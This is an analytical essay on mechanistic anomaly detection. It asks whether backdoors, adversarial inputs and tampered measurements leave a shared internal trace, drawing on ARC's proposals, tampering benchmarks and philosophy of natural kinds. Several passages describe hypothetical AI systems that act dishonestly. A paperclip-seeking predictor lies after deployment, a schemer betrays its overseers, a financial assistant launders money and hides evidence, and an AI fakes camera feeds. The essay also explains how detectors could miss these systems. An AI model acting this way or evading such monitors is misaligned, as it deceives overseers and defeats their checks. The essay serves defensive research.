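# Do backdoors, adversarial inputs and tampered measurements share a common internal signature?

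## The three kinds of anomaly and what a shared signature would be

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to notice when a neural network produces an output for a different reason than it usually does. The name comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. The output itself may look ordinary. When a classifier labels a picture "airplane", the label alone doesn't reveal whether wings and a tail led to it or something else did. Researchers therefore look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives according to a set of weights and passes the results on. Training fixes the weights, but the activations differ from input to input, so they are the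 obvious place to look for signs of an anomaly.

Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists three quite different problems, backdoors, adversarial inputs and measurement tampering, as existing sources of benchmarks for mechanistic anomaly detection. Jenner also notes that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and relies on intuitive judgment. It is therefore uncertain whether the three leave a common trace inside a network or are alike only in being abnormal.

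### What someone altered in each case

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that can reach the label "airplane" through either the features of airplanes or a checkerboard pattern. The pattern leads to "airplane" whatever else the picture shows. An attacker can plant this second route by adding images with the pattern and the chosen label to the training data. Training then stores the association in the weights. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also add the pattern to an image given to the trained model. In the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoors are the only attacks that need control of both the training data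 and the test data.

An adversarial input requires no access to training at all. Someone takes an otherwise ordinary model and alters the input, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The stock example, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" once someone has added a faint perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for making such images:

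$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, and $J$ the cost that training tries to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the cost. The attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, and $\eta$ is the resulting perturbation. In the paper's demonstration $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The attacker reads the weights to compute the gradient but does not change them.

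Measurement tampering means making several measurements report a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a dataset of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it, and each program ends by printing some checks, one of which is whether the word "Diamond" appears in the vault's text description. In a tampered program, one line removes the diamond and another overwrites the function that turns objects into text, so that it always returns "Diamond". Further checks ask about shine and hardness, which a program can also defeat, for instance by leaving behind a rock as hard as a diamond. A language model reads the program to predict what the checks will print, and it correctly predicts "Diamond".

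Roger and colleagues call a case a real positive when all the measurements look good and the outcome occurred, and a fake positive when all the measurements look good but the outcome did not occur. Their main worry is an AI system that tampers with the measurements itself to earn reward. In the benchmark, however, people constructed the tampering by hand, and the model under study only makes predictions.

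| Case | What someone altered | Is the model corrupted? | Is the output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard backdoor | The weights, through training, and then the input, by adding the trigger | Yes | Usually, though a real airplane with a checkerboard on it still gets the right label |
| Panda labelled "gibbon" | The input only | No | Yes |
| Vault that prints "Diamond" | The world and its sensors | No | No, the model correctly predicts misleading measurements |

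Any signature the three anomalies share would have to lie in how the model arrives at its output, compared with how it arrives at similar outputs on ordinary inputs. As the table shows, the three don't all involve a corrupted model, since two of the models are just as their developers left them. They don't all involve an error either, since the model in the vault case makes none.

### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

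That comparison needs a standard of what is normal, usually a trusted set of examples on which people have grounds to believe the model behaves normally. In the task as Keenan and colleagues set it up, a defender receives the trained weights and a trusted set but knows nothing about the training. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms that are also at work on the trusted set or from mechanisms absent there. The defender has no labelled anomalies. Erik Jenner points out that with labels this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem.

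In a trusted set, the process that produces each answer must be trustworthy, as well as the answer itself. The photograph of a real airplane with a checkerboard in the corner gets the correct label, possibly for the wrong reason, and a few such images in the trusted set would teach a detector that the trigger is normal. Keenan and colleagues list this requirement among the limitations of their method. In the tampering benchmarks, the trusted programs are simple enough that people can be confident nothing has interfered with the checks. A drawback is that the untrusted programs are harder and more varied than the trusted ones even when nothing is wrong with them.

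Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC proposed looking for inputs that the model handles unusually, and noted that either can occur without the other. The perturbed panda photograph looks unchanged to the eye, but the model processes it differently enough to change the label. An example of the opposite case is a vault program in which a protector adds a piece of shiny glass, a robber steals the glass, and the diamond never moves. The code may be unlike anything in the trusted set, but the checks come out positive for the ordinary reason that the diamond is there. An input that is unlike the trusted set but handled properly is a harmless novelty.

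The same difficulty arises in practice with robots. *TMT* (2026) deals with backdoors in models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Detectors for these models learn what benign runs look like and flag runs that differ. They will therefore flag an unfamiliar task even when there is no attack. They may well miss a carefully aimed attack, because each movement can be plausible even though the robot is pursuing the wrong object.

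Activations alone do not show whether a network is using an unusual mechanism, because they depend on both the input and how the network processes it. A strange picture produces strange activations even if the network processes it in the usual way. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related point about the tools researchers use to decompose activations. The best known, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Such tools identify which features are active, but not which of the mechanisms in the network's parameters are active. An unusual set of features is therefore some evidence of an unusual mechanism, but it is rather indirect.

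Most of the experiments report an AUROC. A detector gives each input a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For example, 100 anomalies and 100 normal cases make 10,000 pairs, and if the anomaly scores higher in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9.

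Researchers have to choose which cases count as normal, and that choice strongly affects how well a detector appears to work. Roger and colleagues compare fake positives only with real positives, so flagging programs whose checks plainly fail doesn't improve a detector's score. A detector that responds only to novelty can look excellent when the normal cases come from the same source as the trusted set, but it may drop to chance when those cases are replaced with harmless novel ones.

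### Three claims of decreasing strength

Even if one detector does well on backdoors, adversarial inputs and tampered measurements, calling them a single phenomenon could mean at least three different things, with very different implications.

The strongest version of the claim is that a specific internal feature or direction is present in every kind of anomaly. A direction here is a fixed weighted sum of activations, which can be computed for any input. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports something of this form for backdoors in language models. It describes a small set of sparse-autoencoder features that recur across backdoors with different triggers and effects. A common signature would also have to appear for adversarial inputs and tampered measurements. It would have to do so within a single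 network, because the activations of an image classifier do not line up with those of a language model unless someone finds a way to match them. Finding a signature for each kind of anomaly in a different network would therefore not test the claim.

A weaker claim is that the anomalies share a common departure, meaning that all three kinds lie far from the trusted set by the same measure, though possibly in different directions. This would still be very useful to engineers, who could install one alarm instead of three, but scientists would learn much less from it about what the anomalies are.

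The weakest claim is that the anomalies share only a negative description, "not the normal mechanism". On this claim, each departs from normal in its own way, and a single measure might not detect them all. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) recounts an idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that shows why so little follows from such a description. Some predicates are projectible, meaning that observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones, and Quine proposed that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. A black raven supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, does not seem to support it, even though the hypothesis is logically equivalent to "all non-black objects are non-ravens". Normal processing could likewise be projectible when its complement is not. A detector might then learn a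 lot about the next normal case from a thousand normal examples, but nothing about vaults from a thousand checkerboards.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The difference between a signature and a departure is easiest to see with a measure that detectors really use. Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a point from the trusted mean in units of the trusted spread. *DUP* (2025) makes it one ingredient of an anomaly score for backdoors in language models, and Keenan and colleagues use it as a baseline. For a vector of activations $x$, a trusted mean $\mu$ and a trusted covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together), it is

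$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

If the activations are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's offset from the mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

Take a network with only two activations, uncorrelated on the trusted set, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. Let a backdoored input land at (0, 2), an adversarial one at (0, −2) and a tampered one at (8, 0). The distances are

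$$\sqrt{\tfrac{0^2}{4}+\tfrac{2^2}{0.25}} = 4, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{0^2}{4}+\tfrac{(-2)^2}{0.25}} = 4, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{8^2}{4}+\tfrac{0^2}{0.25}} = 4.$$

The tampered point is four times as far from the centre as the other two when measured with a ruler, but all three are equally far in units of the trusted spread. If the trusted points follow a Gaussian distribution, only about one in 3,000 is at distance 4 or more. An alarm set at 3 would catch all three anomalies and go off for about 1% of normal inputs.

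But these anomalies have no direction in common. The backdoored and adversarial points lie exactly opposite each other, so any weighted sum of the two activations that is positive for one is negative for the other. A detector trained only on backdoored examples might learn that a high second coordinate indicates an anomaly. The tampered input has a second coordinate of 0, like the average normal input, so this rule does no better than chance on it. The adversarial input scores lower than almost every normal one, so the rule's AUROC there is close to 0, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

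If the anomalies are instead at (0, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, 2), their Mahalanobis distances are 4, 4.12 and 4.12, almost the same as before, and the distance alarm works about as well. But the rule learned from backdoors now catches all of them, because they share a second coordinate of 2, which is a common signature. A distance detector can therefore work well whether or not the anomalies share a signature.

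Anomalies can form separate groups and still have something in common, just as the same three points lie well apart but share a coordinate. Keenan and colleagues ran clean, backdoored and adversarial images, along with images from an unrelated dataset, through one backdoored classifier and mapped how similarly the network processed them. The different types formed separate groups. We would expect this result if the anomalies had a common departure but no common signature, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all anomalies are alike inside the network. It does not strictly rule out a smaller shared component.

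The formula doesn't take mechanisms into account, so harmless novelty can also produce a large distance. A clear photograph from an unfamiliar camera might land at (−8, 0), where its distance is again 4. An anomaly that lands at (1, 0) has a distance of 0.5, which is too small to trigger the alarm.

### Method transfer and detector transfer

Researchers use "generalization" for two different experimental results. In method transfer, the same detection method works on a new kind of anomaly, with or without refitting. For example, a researcher might use Mahalanobis distances to catch triggers in an image classifier, then refit the same formula to a language model's activations to catch tampering. In detector transfer, a detector trained on one kind of anomaly works unchanged on another.

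Method transfer is evidence of a common departure at most. That evidence is stronger when one fitted detector in one network catches several kinds of anomaly with the same score. It is weaker when the researcher refits the method or picks a new layer for each problem, since that shows only that each anomaly departs from normal somewhere. A distance detector fitted only to trusted examples may catch both backdoors and adversarial inputs without refitting. This is not detector transfer, though it looks similar, because the detector was fitted only to normal examples and never learned what any anomaly looks like.

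Detector transfer would support a common signature. To test for transfer between backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues picked ten features from a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, trained a classifier on those features to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, and then applied it without retraining to backdoors it had not been trained on. If a classifier trained like that also caught adversarial inputs and tampered measurements, the case for a signature would be strong but not conclusive. The classifier might have picked up something incidental to both sets of anomalies, such as odd phrasing, which could be checked by running it on harmless inputs with the same oddity. Failure to transfer would also be ambiguous, since a detector trained on one kind of anomaly can rely on a cue peculiar to that kind and miss one that all of them share.

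### Three tests of a natural category

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several proposed criteria, some contentious, for distinguishing a real grouping from a convenient label. Two of these criteria apply well to neural networks, and the problem of harmless novelty adds a third test.

Members of the category should share a cause or a trace. Jade fails this test because the name covers two distinct minerals that people once took for one. Members should also share something beyond the property used to pick them out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of round and green things, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls and have nothing else in common. If researchers define anomalies as whatever lies far from the trusted set, then that distance cannot count as a discovery about them.

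This test need not require a single feature present in every case. On a widely held view, a natural kind is a loose cluster of properties held together by some causal mechanism, and members may lack some of them. Several overlapping traces with a common cause could then be enough, even without a strict signature. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Craver doubts that such clusters can be fully independent of human choices, because convention plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one ends and another begins. In a network, choosing a different layer or feature dictionary might make the same two anomalies look related or unrelated. A shared trace that survives such changes is much stronger evidence than one that appears under a single choice.

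What researchers learn about some members of a category should apply to others. Someone who has studied a few samples of water can predict how the next will behave, and the category is useful mostly because it allows such predictions. Detector transfer is the most direct test of this here. Interventions provide another test. If suppressing a feature disarms a backdoor, researchers can check whether suppressing the same feature also restores the correct label for the adversarial panda image. Method transfer is weaker evidence because what carries over is knowledge about normal inputs.

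The category should also exclude harmless novelty. John Stuart Mill remarked that white things share a property but form no natural kind, and the same may be true of unfamiliar things. If a proposed signature of anomalous mechanisms appears just as strongly when a robot is given a new task, or when a program does something odd but leaves the diamond where it was, it is a signature of unfamiliarity. An experiment can check this only if it includes normal cases that differ from the trusted set about as much as the anomalies do. Without them, even an AUROC of 1 would not show whether the signature detects anomalous mechanisms or just unfamiliarity.

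## The argument from normal and unusual reasons

The main argument for treating these anomalies as one problem comes from Paul Christiano's 2022 post, in which ARC introduced mechanistic anomaly detection. The post describes joint work with Mark Xu that began with a narrower question. When a model predicts that cameras will show a diamond in its vault, is that prediction based on the diamond being there or on someone fooling the cameras? Christiano and Xu proposed to find out why the diamond normally appears on camera and then check whether the same reason applies in the new case. The method isn't specific to diamonds, so Christiano then applied it to backdoors and to AI systems that deceive their overseers.

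### Explaining a behaviour, then checking the explanation

The recipe starts with a function $f$ that turns each input into a number. It combines the model with some property of the output, such as how confidently the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted set, $f$ varies around an average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and the researcher looks for an explanation of that behaviour. When a new input $x^*$ arrives, the researcher computes

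$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

and asks how much of this difference the explanation accounts for. If it accounts for nearly all of it, the model is producing its output for normal reasons, however strange the input. If most of the difference is left over, $x^*$ is a mechanistic anomaly.

Christiano asks for an explanation of the model's prediction in terms of its weights and inputs, with no mention of training. It is true that the model predicts a steady diamond because training favoured accurate predictions and diamonds tend to stay where people put them, but that explanation is useless here because a prediction that tampered cameras will show a diamond is accurate too. For a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, which hardly changes from one frame to the next, so the image hardly changes either.

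If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because different atoms are reflecting the light. The explanation also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, because the image no longer comes from light reflected off the diamond. Christiano considers a replica with every atom in the same position. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. If a robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks we could plausibly define that as not stealing it.

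The argument's weak point is the word "explanation". Christiano said in 2022 that ARC had no adequate definition of one. ARC hoped to get a definition from heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof and which further arguments can overturn.

### A circuit that accepts for two reasons

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter of work done at ARC, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A circuit takes three positive integers $(a, b, c)$ and accepts them if

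$$\max(a,b) = \max(b,c).$$

The usual reason for accepting is that $b$ is the largest of the three numbers, or ties for largest, so both sides equal $b$. But (5, 2, 5) also passes, even though $b$ is the smallest number, because $a$ and $c$ happen to be equal, which makes both sides 5.

If the numbers run from 1 to 100, there are a million possible triples, and the circuit accepts 343,300 of them. In 338,350 of these, $b$ is at least as large as the other two. The other 4,950, about 1.4% of the accepted triples, pass only because $a$ equals $c$.

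Neyman imagines an ideal algorithm that estimates the circuit's output using only the arguments it is given. Suppose its only argument is the proof that the circuit accepts whenever $b$ is largest. For (3, 7, 4) it should return 1. For (5, 2, 5) it should return something close to 0, even though the circuit accepts. The circuit's average output over all triples is about 0.34, so in both cases the actual output of 1 is about 0.66 above average. The proof accounts for all of that difference at (3, 7, 4) and none of it at (5, 2, 5).

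The algorithm is hypothetical, and the claim that distinct mechanisms in a large network can always be distinguished is a separate conjecture. Still, the example gives "accepts for a different reason" a fairly exact meaning if someone has already decided which reasons count as usual.

### Backdoors, deception and adversarial inputs

Backdoors fit the recipe easily. Let $f$ be an image classifier's score for "airplane" and the trusted set be clean photographs. Wings and tails explain why the score is high for some photographs and low for others, but they don't explain a high score for a cat with a checkerboard in the corner. Christiano recommends backdoors as a test case because they provide two qualitatively different mechanisms and make it easy to see whether a detection method works. He would be most impressed if the defender committed to a method first, the attacker then chose how to plant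 the backdoor, and the defender still won reliably.

Applying the argument to deception takes more interpretation. Christiano imagines a video-predicting model that secretly aims to maximize paperclips, a stock example in AI safety of a pointless goal. During training it predicts honestly because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it predicts falsely to help a robot rebellion that will make more paperclips. Its outputs in training vary with its beliefs about the videos while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in deployment they vary with its strategy. Christiano hopes a detector could pick up this change even though both cases involve the same parts of the network. Neyman's version is an AI financial assistant rewarded for profits that pass a legal check. It normally makes good trades, but on a new occasion it might launder money and hide the evidence.

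Christiano does not list adversarial inputs among his applications, and they are harder to place. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) describe adversarial inputs as coming from an unusual distribution of inputs, and backdoored models as having an unusual relation between inputs and outputs. They treat both as separate from the question of whether a model reaches its outputs for the normal reasons. That division looks too neat, at least for backdoors, because a model that responds to a planted checkerboard is clearly reaching its output for an abnormal reason.

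The recipe gives no single answer for the panda. Let $f$ be the score for "gibbon". If the network detects a gibbon's face and long arms on trusted photographs, that explanation fails on the perturbed panda, and the panda is an anomaly. But perhaps the network adds up thousands of faint cues and answers "gibbon" when the total is high enough. That explanation covers the panda as well as any real gibbon, because the perturbation raised the total. The right explanation depends on the network. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, for instance, detectors based on activations caught adversarial examples in non-robust vision models but missed them in robust ones.

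One of Christiano's toy problems has a similar ambiguity, because whether there is an anomaly depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A program draws a picture from a list of shapes, and a detector fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually the list contains that square, but occasionally four unrelated lines happen to form one. If $f$ covers only the detector, nothing unusual has happened even then, because the detector handles the picture as it always does. Christiano wants $f$ to include the drawing program as well, in which case the square has an unusual origin.

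### Unusual compared with what?

Neyman's circuit has two reasons for accepting only under one way of explaining it. Another explanation is that the circuit accepts exactly when the largest number in the triple appears in both pairs, $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$. In (3, 7, 4), the 7 belongs to both pairs, and in (5, 2, 5), each pair contains a 5. This explanation is correct and covers every accepted triple, so an estimator that used it would not treat (5, 2, 5) as anomalous. A narrower explanation could cover only the cases in which $b$ is strictly largest. Under that explanation, (7, 7, 3) would be an anomaly, although it is normal under Neyman's.

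Which reasons count as usual also depends on the trusted set. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 100, the triples that pass only because $a$ equals $c$ make up over 10% of the accepted ones. A researcher who wanted to explain at least 95% of acceptances would then have to include that reason among the usual ones, but could leave it out if the numbers ran up to 100.

So far the circuit has only one unusual reason, which makes unusual reasons look more like a single category than they are. Suppose an attacker alters the circuit so that it also accepts whenever $a$ is 77. Now (77, 2, 5) passes, and the proof about $b$ explains it no better than it explains (5, 2, 5). Neyman's estimator should give both triples a value near 0 and flag both. But someone who had studied a thousand triples with $a$ equal to $c$ would not know that 77 was special. The two unusual reasons share almost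 nothing except their departure from the normal one, and that gives no grounds for expecting a common signature.

ARC's fuller version of the recipe has a similar problem. It allows many reasons for one behaviour and assumes that the researcher doesn't know which are bad. The researcher believes only that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, $\varepsilon$, of trusted cases. Any set of reasons that covers the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ could then be the complete set of good ones, and a new input passes only if every such set explains it. The trusted cases might break down as follows, using invented numbers.

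| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock holds | 9.3% |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.3% |

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, every qualifying set of reasons must include the lock, because a set without it covers at most 90.7% of cases. Inputs where the lock holds will therefore pass. But a set can omit both the alarm and the tampering and still qualify, since it can cover 99.3% of cases. The procedure therefore flags an honest alarm along with the tampering, because both are rare. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.35% would stop it from flagging the alarm, but the researcher would then have to be more confident that the trusted set is clean. Christiano regards this type of false positive as mild and manageable.

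Many mechanistic anomalies aren't bad. Christiano suggests practising detection methods on a language model that writes that a character screams. The model might write this because it represents the character as scared or as excited. If all the trusted stories have scared characters, the excited scream is an anomaly by the definition, but nobody would want a detector to flag it. Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about the proposal, and one of the core problems they discussed was how to relate mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour.

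### What philosophers require of a kind

The idea that a natural kind is a loose cluster of properties comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, trace it to a challenge Boyd found in Ian Hacking's work. If a category has fuzzy boundaries, perhaps people invented the grouping rather than finding it in nature. Boyd answered that the grouping results from the mechanism behind the cluster, so it doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

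Backdoors might meet that standard. The link that training stores in the weights could explain why triggered inputs resemble one another in several ways at once. A mechanism that does this for all the anomalies is much harder to find. People create backdoors by poisoning training data, adversarial inputs by computing a perturbation, and tampered measurements by overwriting a Python function. For comparison, *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) argues that individual diseases are kinds of Boyd's type, because each has a mechanism that ties together its symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment. Measles and malaria could each be such a kind even if illness in general is not a natural kind.

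The lack of a common mechanism isn't decisive, though. Onishi and Serpico also report Matthew Slater's objection to Boyd that chemical species and elementary particles have stable clusters of properties with no plausible homeostatic mechanism behind them. Backdoors, adversarial inputs and tampering could likewise share a stable set of internal properties that nobody can yet explain. But someone would have to find those properties in actual networks, because they don't follow from the definition of an unusual reason.

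Carl Craver's point about convention is more directly relevant to the recipe. Onishi and Serpico divide the argument of Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) into problems about a mechanism's boundaries, the level of detail at which to describe it, and the match between mechanisms and clusters. The square detector illustrates the boundary problem, because including the drawing program creates an anomaly. The circuit illustrates the problem about detail, because a more general explanation makes the anomaly disappear.

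The matching problem arises because causes and effects don't correspond one to one. Onishi and Serpico cite tertiary syphilis, in which the same cause can lead to different mechanisms and sets of symptoms. They also describe the reverse, in which several causes lead to one mechanism and one set of symptoms. In a network, then, two attacks with different origins might use the same internal route, while two copies of the same attack might use different ones. A researcher who sorts anomalies by origin could therefore disagree with one who sorts them by internal route, without either making a mistake.

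This does not make the categories imaginary. Once someone has fixed the circuit, the trusted set and the explanation, it is a fact that the explanation does not cover (5, 2, 5). Onishi and Serpico note that a category can depend on the purpose of an inquiry and still be objective. An engineer who wants an alarm can sensibly choose the level of explanation to suit the threat. But that choice is a poor basis for claiming to have discovered that the threats are one phenomenon, because the grouping may change with it.

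### Honest surprises and habitual schemers

Christiano saw early on that the recipe might also flag harmless behaviour. For example, there may be no attempted robberies in the trusted cases. If a robber then turns up in deployment and the AI keeps the diamond safe with a clever defence, the diamond is still on camera, but for a new reason. A detector may therefore flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

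Dávid Matolcsi (2025), who used to work on ARC's theory, presses this point in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* with the example of a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots, a technology that appears nowhere in the trusted set. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as a normal reason for the diamond to be in place and still count tampering as unusual. Others at ARC accept that such false alarms will occur but expect them only in outlandish situations. He suspects that a slightly different model of drill would be enough to cause one. He admits that the disagreement is hard even to state properly when no algorithm exists to produce the alarms.

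His other objection is that the recipe would miss a schemer's betrayal of its overseers. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves its long-term plan to gain power. Matolcsi argues that it may betray its overseers for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever was most useful for gaining power at the time. It may also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, in which case the subversion is not wholly new either.

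Christiano's paperclip example depends on a finer description, in which the model's decision to be honest stays fixed throughout training and its later decision to deceive is new. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. But the two objections require opposite changes to the explanation of normal behaviour. It has to be broad enough to accept the nanobots, something like "the AI stops the robber", yet narrow enough to exclude "the AI does what serves its plan", or it won't catch the schemer. There may be a level of explanation that handles both cases, but Matolcsi says he never understood why ARC believed there must be one, and the 2022 argument doesn't give a reason.

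### Half-finished tampering

ARC has a reply for tampering that relies on having more than one sensor. In Christiano's version, a camera is pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate sits under it. In the trusted cases, the sensors agree because both respond to the diamond. A clever defence preserves this connection because it keeps the diamond in place. Tampering makes each sensor give a good reading separately, so their agreement no longer comes from the diamond.

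To detect the difference, ARC would search for an explanation that still covers the trusted cases and accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input, but accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between the sensors. Tampering has such an explanation, which includes the robber's effects on the camera and the plate but leaves out the fact that a single act of tampering makes the two readings vary together. A clever defence has none, because the explanation must include the safe diamond to account for each reading, and the trusted cases already require it to include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors.

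Matolcsi describes a version based on unfinished plans. An honest AI might lock the door and bar the window. If it omits either step, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will then all show an empty vault. A dishonest AI might take the diamond and fake the feed from each camera. If it leaves one camera alone, that camera will show an empty vault while the others show a diamond. With three cameras, there are eight combinations of faked and untouched feeds, and six of them produce contradictory pictures. One could therefore use the model to predict the results of carrying out various parts of a proposed plan, and reject the plan if any part produces a contradiction. The nanobot defence would pass this test, since half a swarm would either save the diamond or lose it, and the cameras would match in both cases.

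Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has four doubts about it.

- Nobody knows how to do this in a principled way. Deleting random pieces of a plan, or adding noise to a model's activations, may well expose some tampering, and he supports such experiments. But he sees only a tenuous connection between them and ARC's work on explanations.
- The number of partial plans grows exponentially. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion subsets. An efficient search could probably get around this, so it worries him least.
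- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Half of a hiring plan probably yields either competent accomplices or none, and neither produces a contradiction. ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the fact that an accomplice will fake the second camera. But explanations of honest success also contain facts like the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted pictures would stay coherent without them.
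- The robber might be the one who tampers. An honest AI then has to guard the cameras as well as the diamond. If it does only part of the job, the robber may take the diamond and fake one camera while another still shows the empty vault. The test would reject an honest plan. ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution.

An AI that hires accomplices could therefore pass the test, and an AI that guards the cameras could fail it. Incoherence looks more like a frequent symptom of tampering than a definition of it. Even so, it is the most specific internal mark proposed in this debate. It applies only to tampering, because it requires several measurements that normally have a common cause. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon gives only one label, even if someone removes half the perturbation, so there is no other measurement to conflict with it. The same is true with half a checkerboard.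 A schemer that openly steals the diamond because it no longer fears its overseers leaves every camera correctly showing an empty vault, so the measurements agree.

The mark also differs from the signatures that experimenters usually look for. It consists of what the model would predict if parts of a plan were missing, so a researcher has to intervene to see it. A detector that reads the activations for the complete plan might miss it. If ARC's reply works, it solves the false-alarm problem for tampering by using a property that backdoors and adversarial inputs need not have, which weakens the case for treating all three as one category.

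### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

By the time Matolcsi wrote, ARC was often working on a simpler problem to avoid the confusion over what counts as an anomaly. It assumed a slow model that people trust and a faster, smarter model trained to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given, and the task is to notice this without running the slow model. The definition is clear, but Matolcsi doubts it helps much in practice. For example, a strong chess program may often choose the same move as an exhaustive search of all possible games, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to the steps of the search.

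Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says his main focus for the next six months is finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and address misalignment. Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the difficulty of finding such explanations. According to a comment on the post, ARC has much clearer answers to most of the questions in it than it had in 2025.

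Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's agenda, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026. The main plan is to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Like the comparison with a trusted model, this plan specifies the bad outcome in advance, so it doesn't require unusual reasons to form a category of their own. The researcher expects that working anomaly detection would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend), and many colleagues remain optimistic about it. But nobody has yet stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well.

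## What mathematics says about telling mechanisms apart

Researchers have exact definitions and theorems for backdoors considered on their own. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender.

### A game with a random trigger

Each function in the game maps a string of $n$ bits to 0 or 1 and belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$ that both players know, such as the decision trees below a certain size.

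1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ picks the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
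4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the function in full and run it on random inputs, and must then accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input, so a defender can detect it only from how the function handles it. The game therefore separates unusual handling from unusual inputs more cleanly than most experiments do. But it includes no harmless unfamiliar inputs, so its theorems don't show how to avoid false alarms on them.

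The order of the moves matters. Suppose the class contains only functions that return 1 on a single string and 0 on all others, and the attacker could choose both $f$ and $f^*$ after seeing the trigger. The attacker could then, in effect, remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by picking an $f$ that returns 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that returns 1 on some other random string. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, the accompanying input would be random and unrelated to the function's special string, so no defender could do better than guess.

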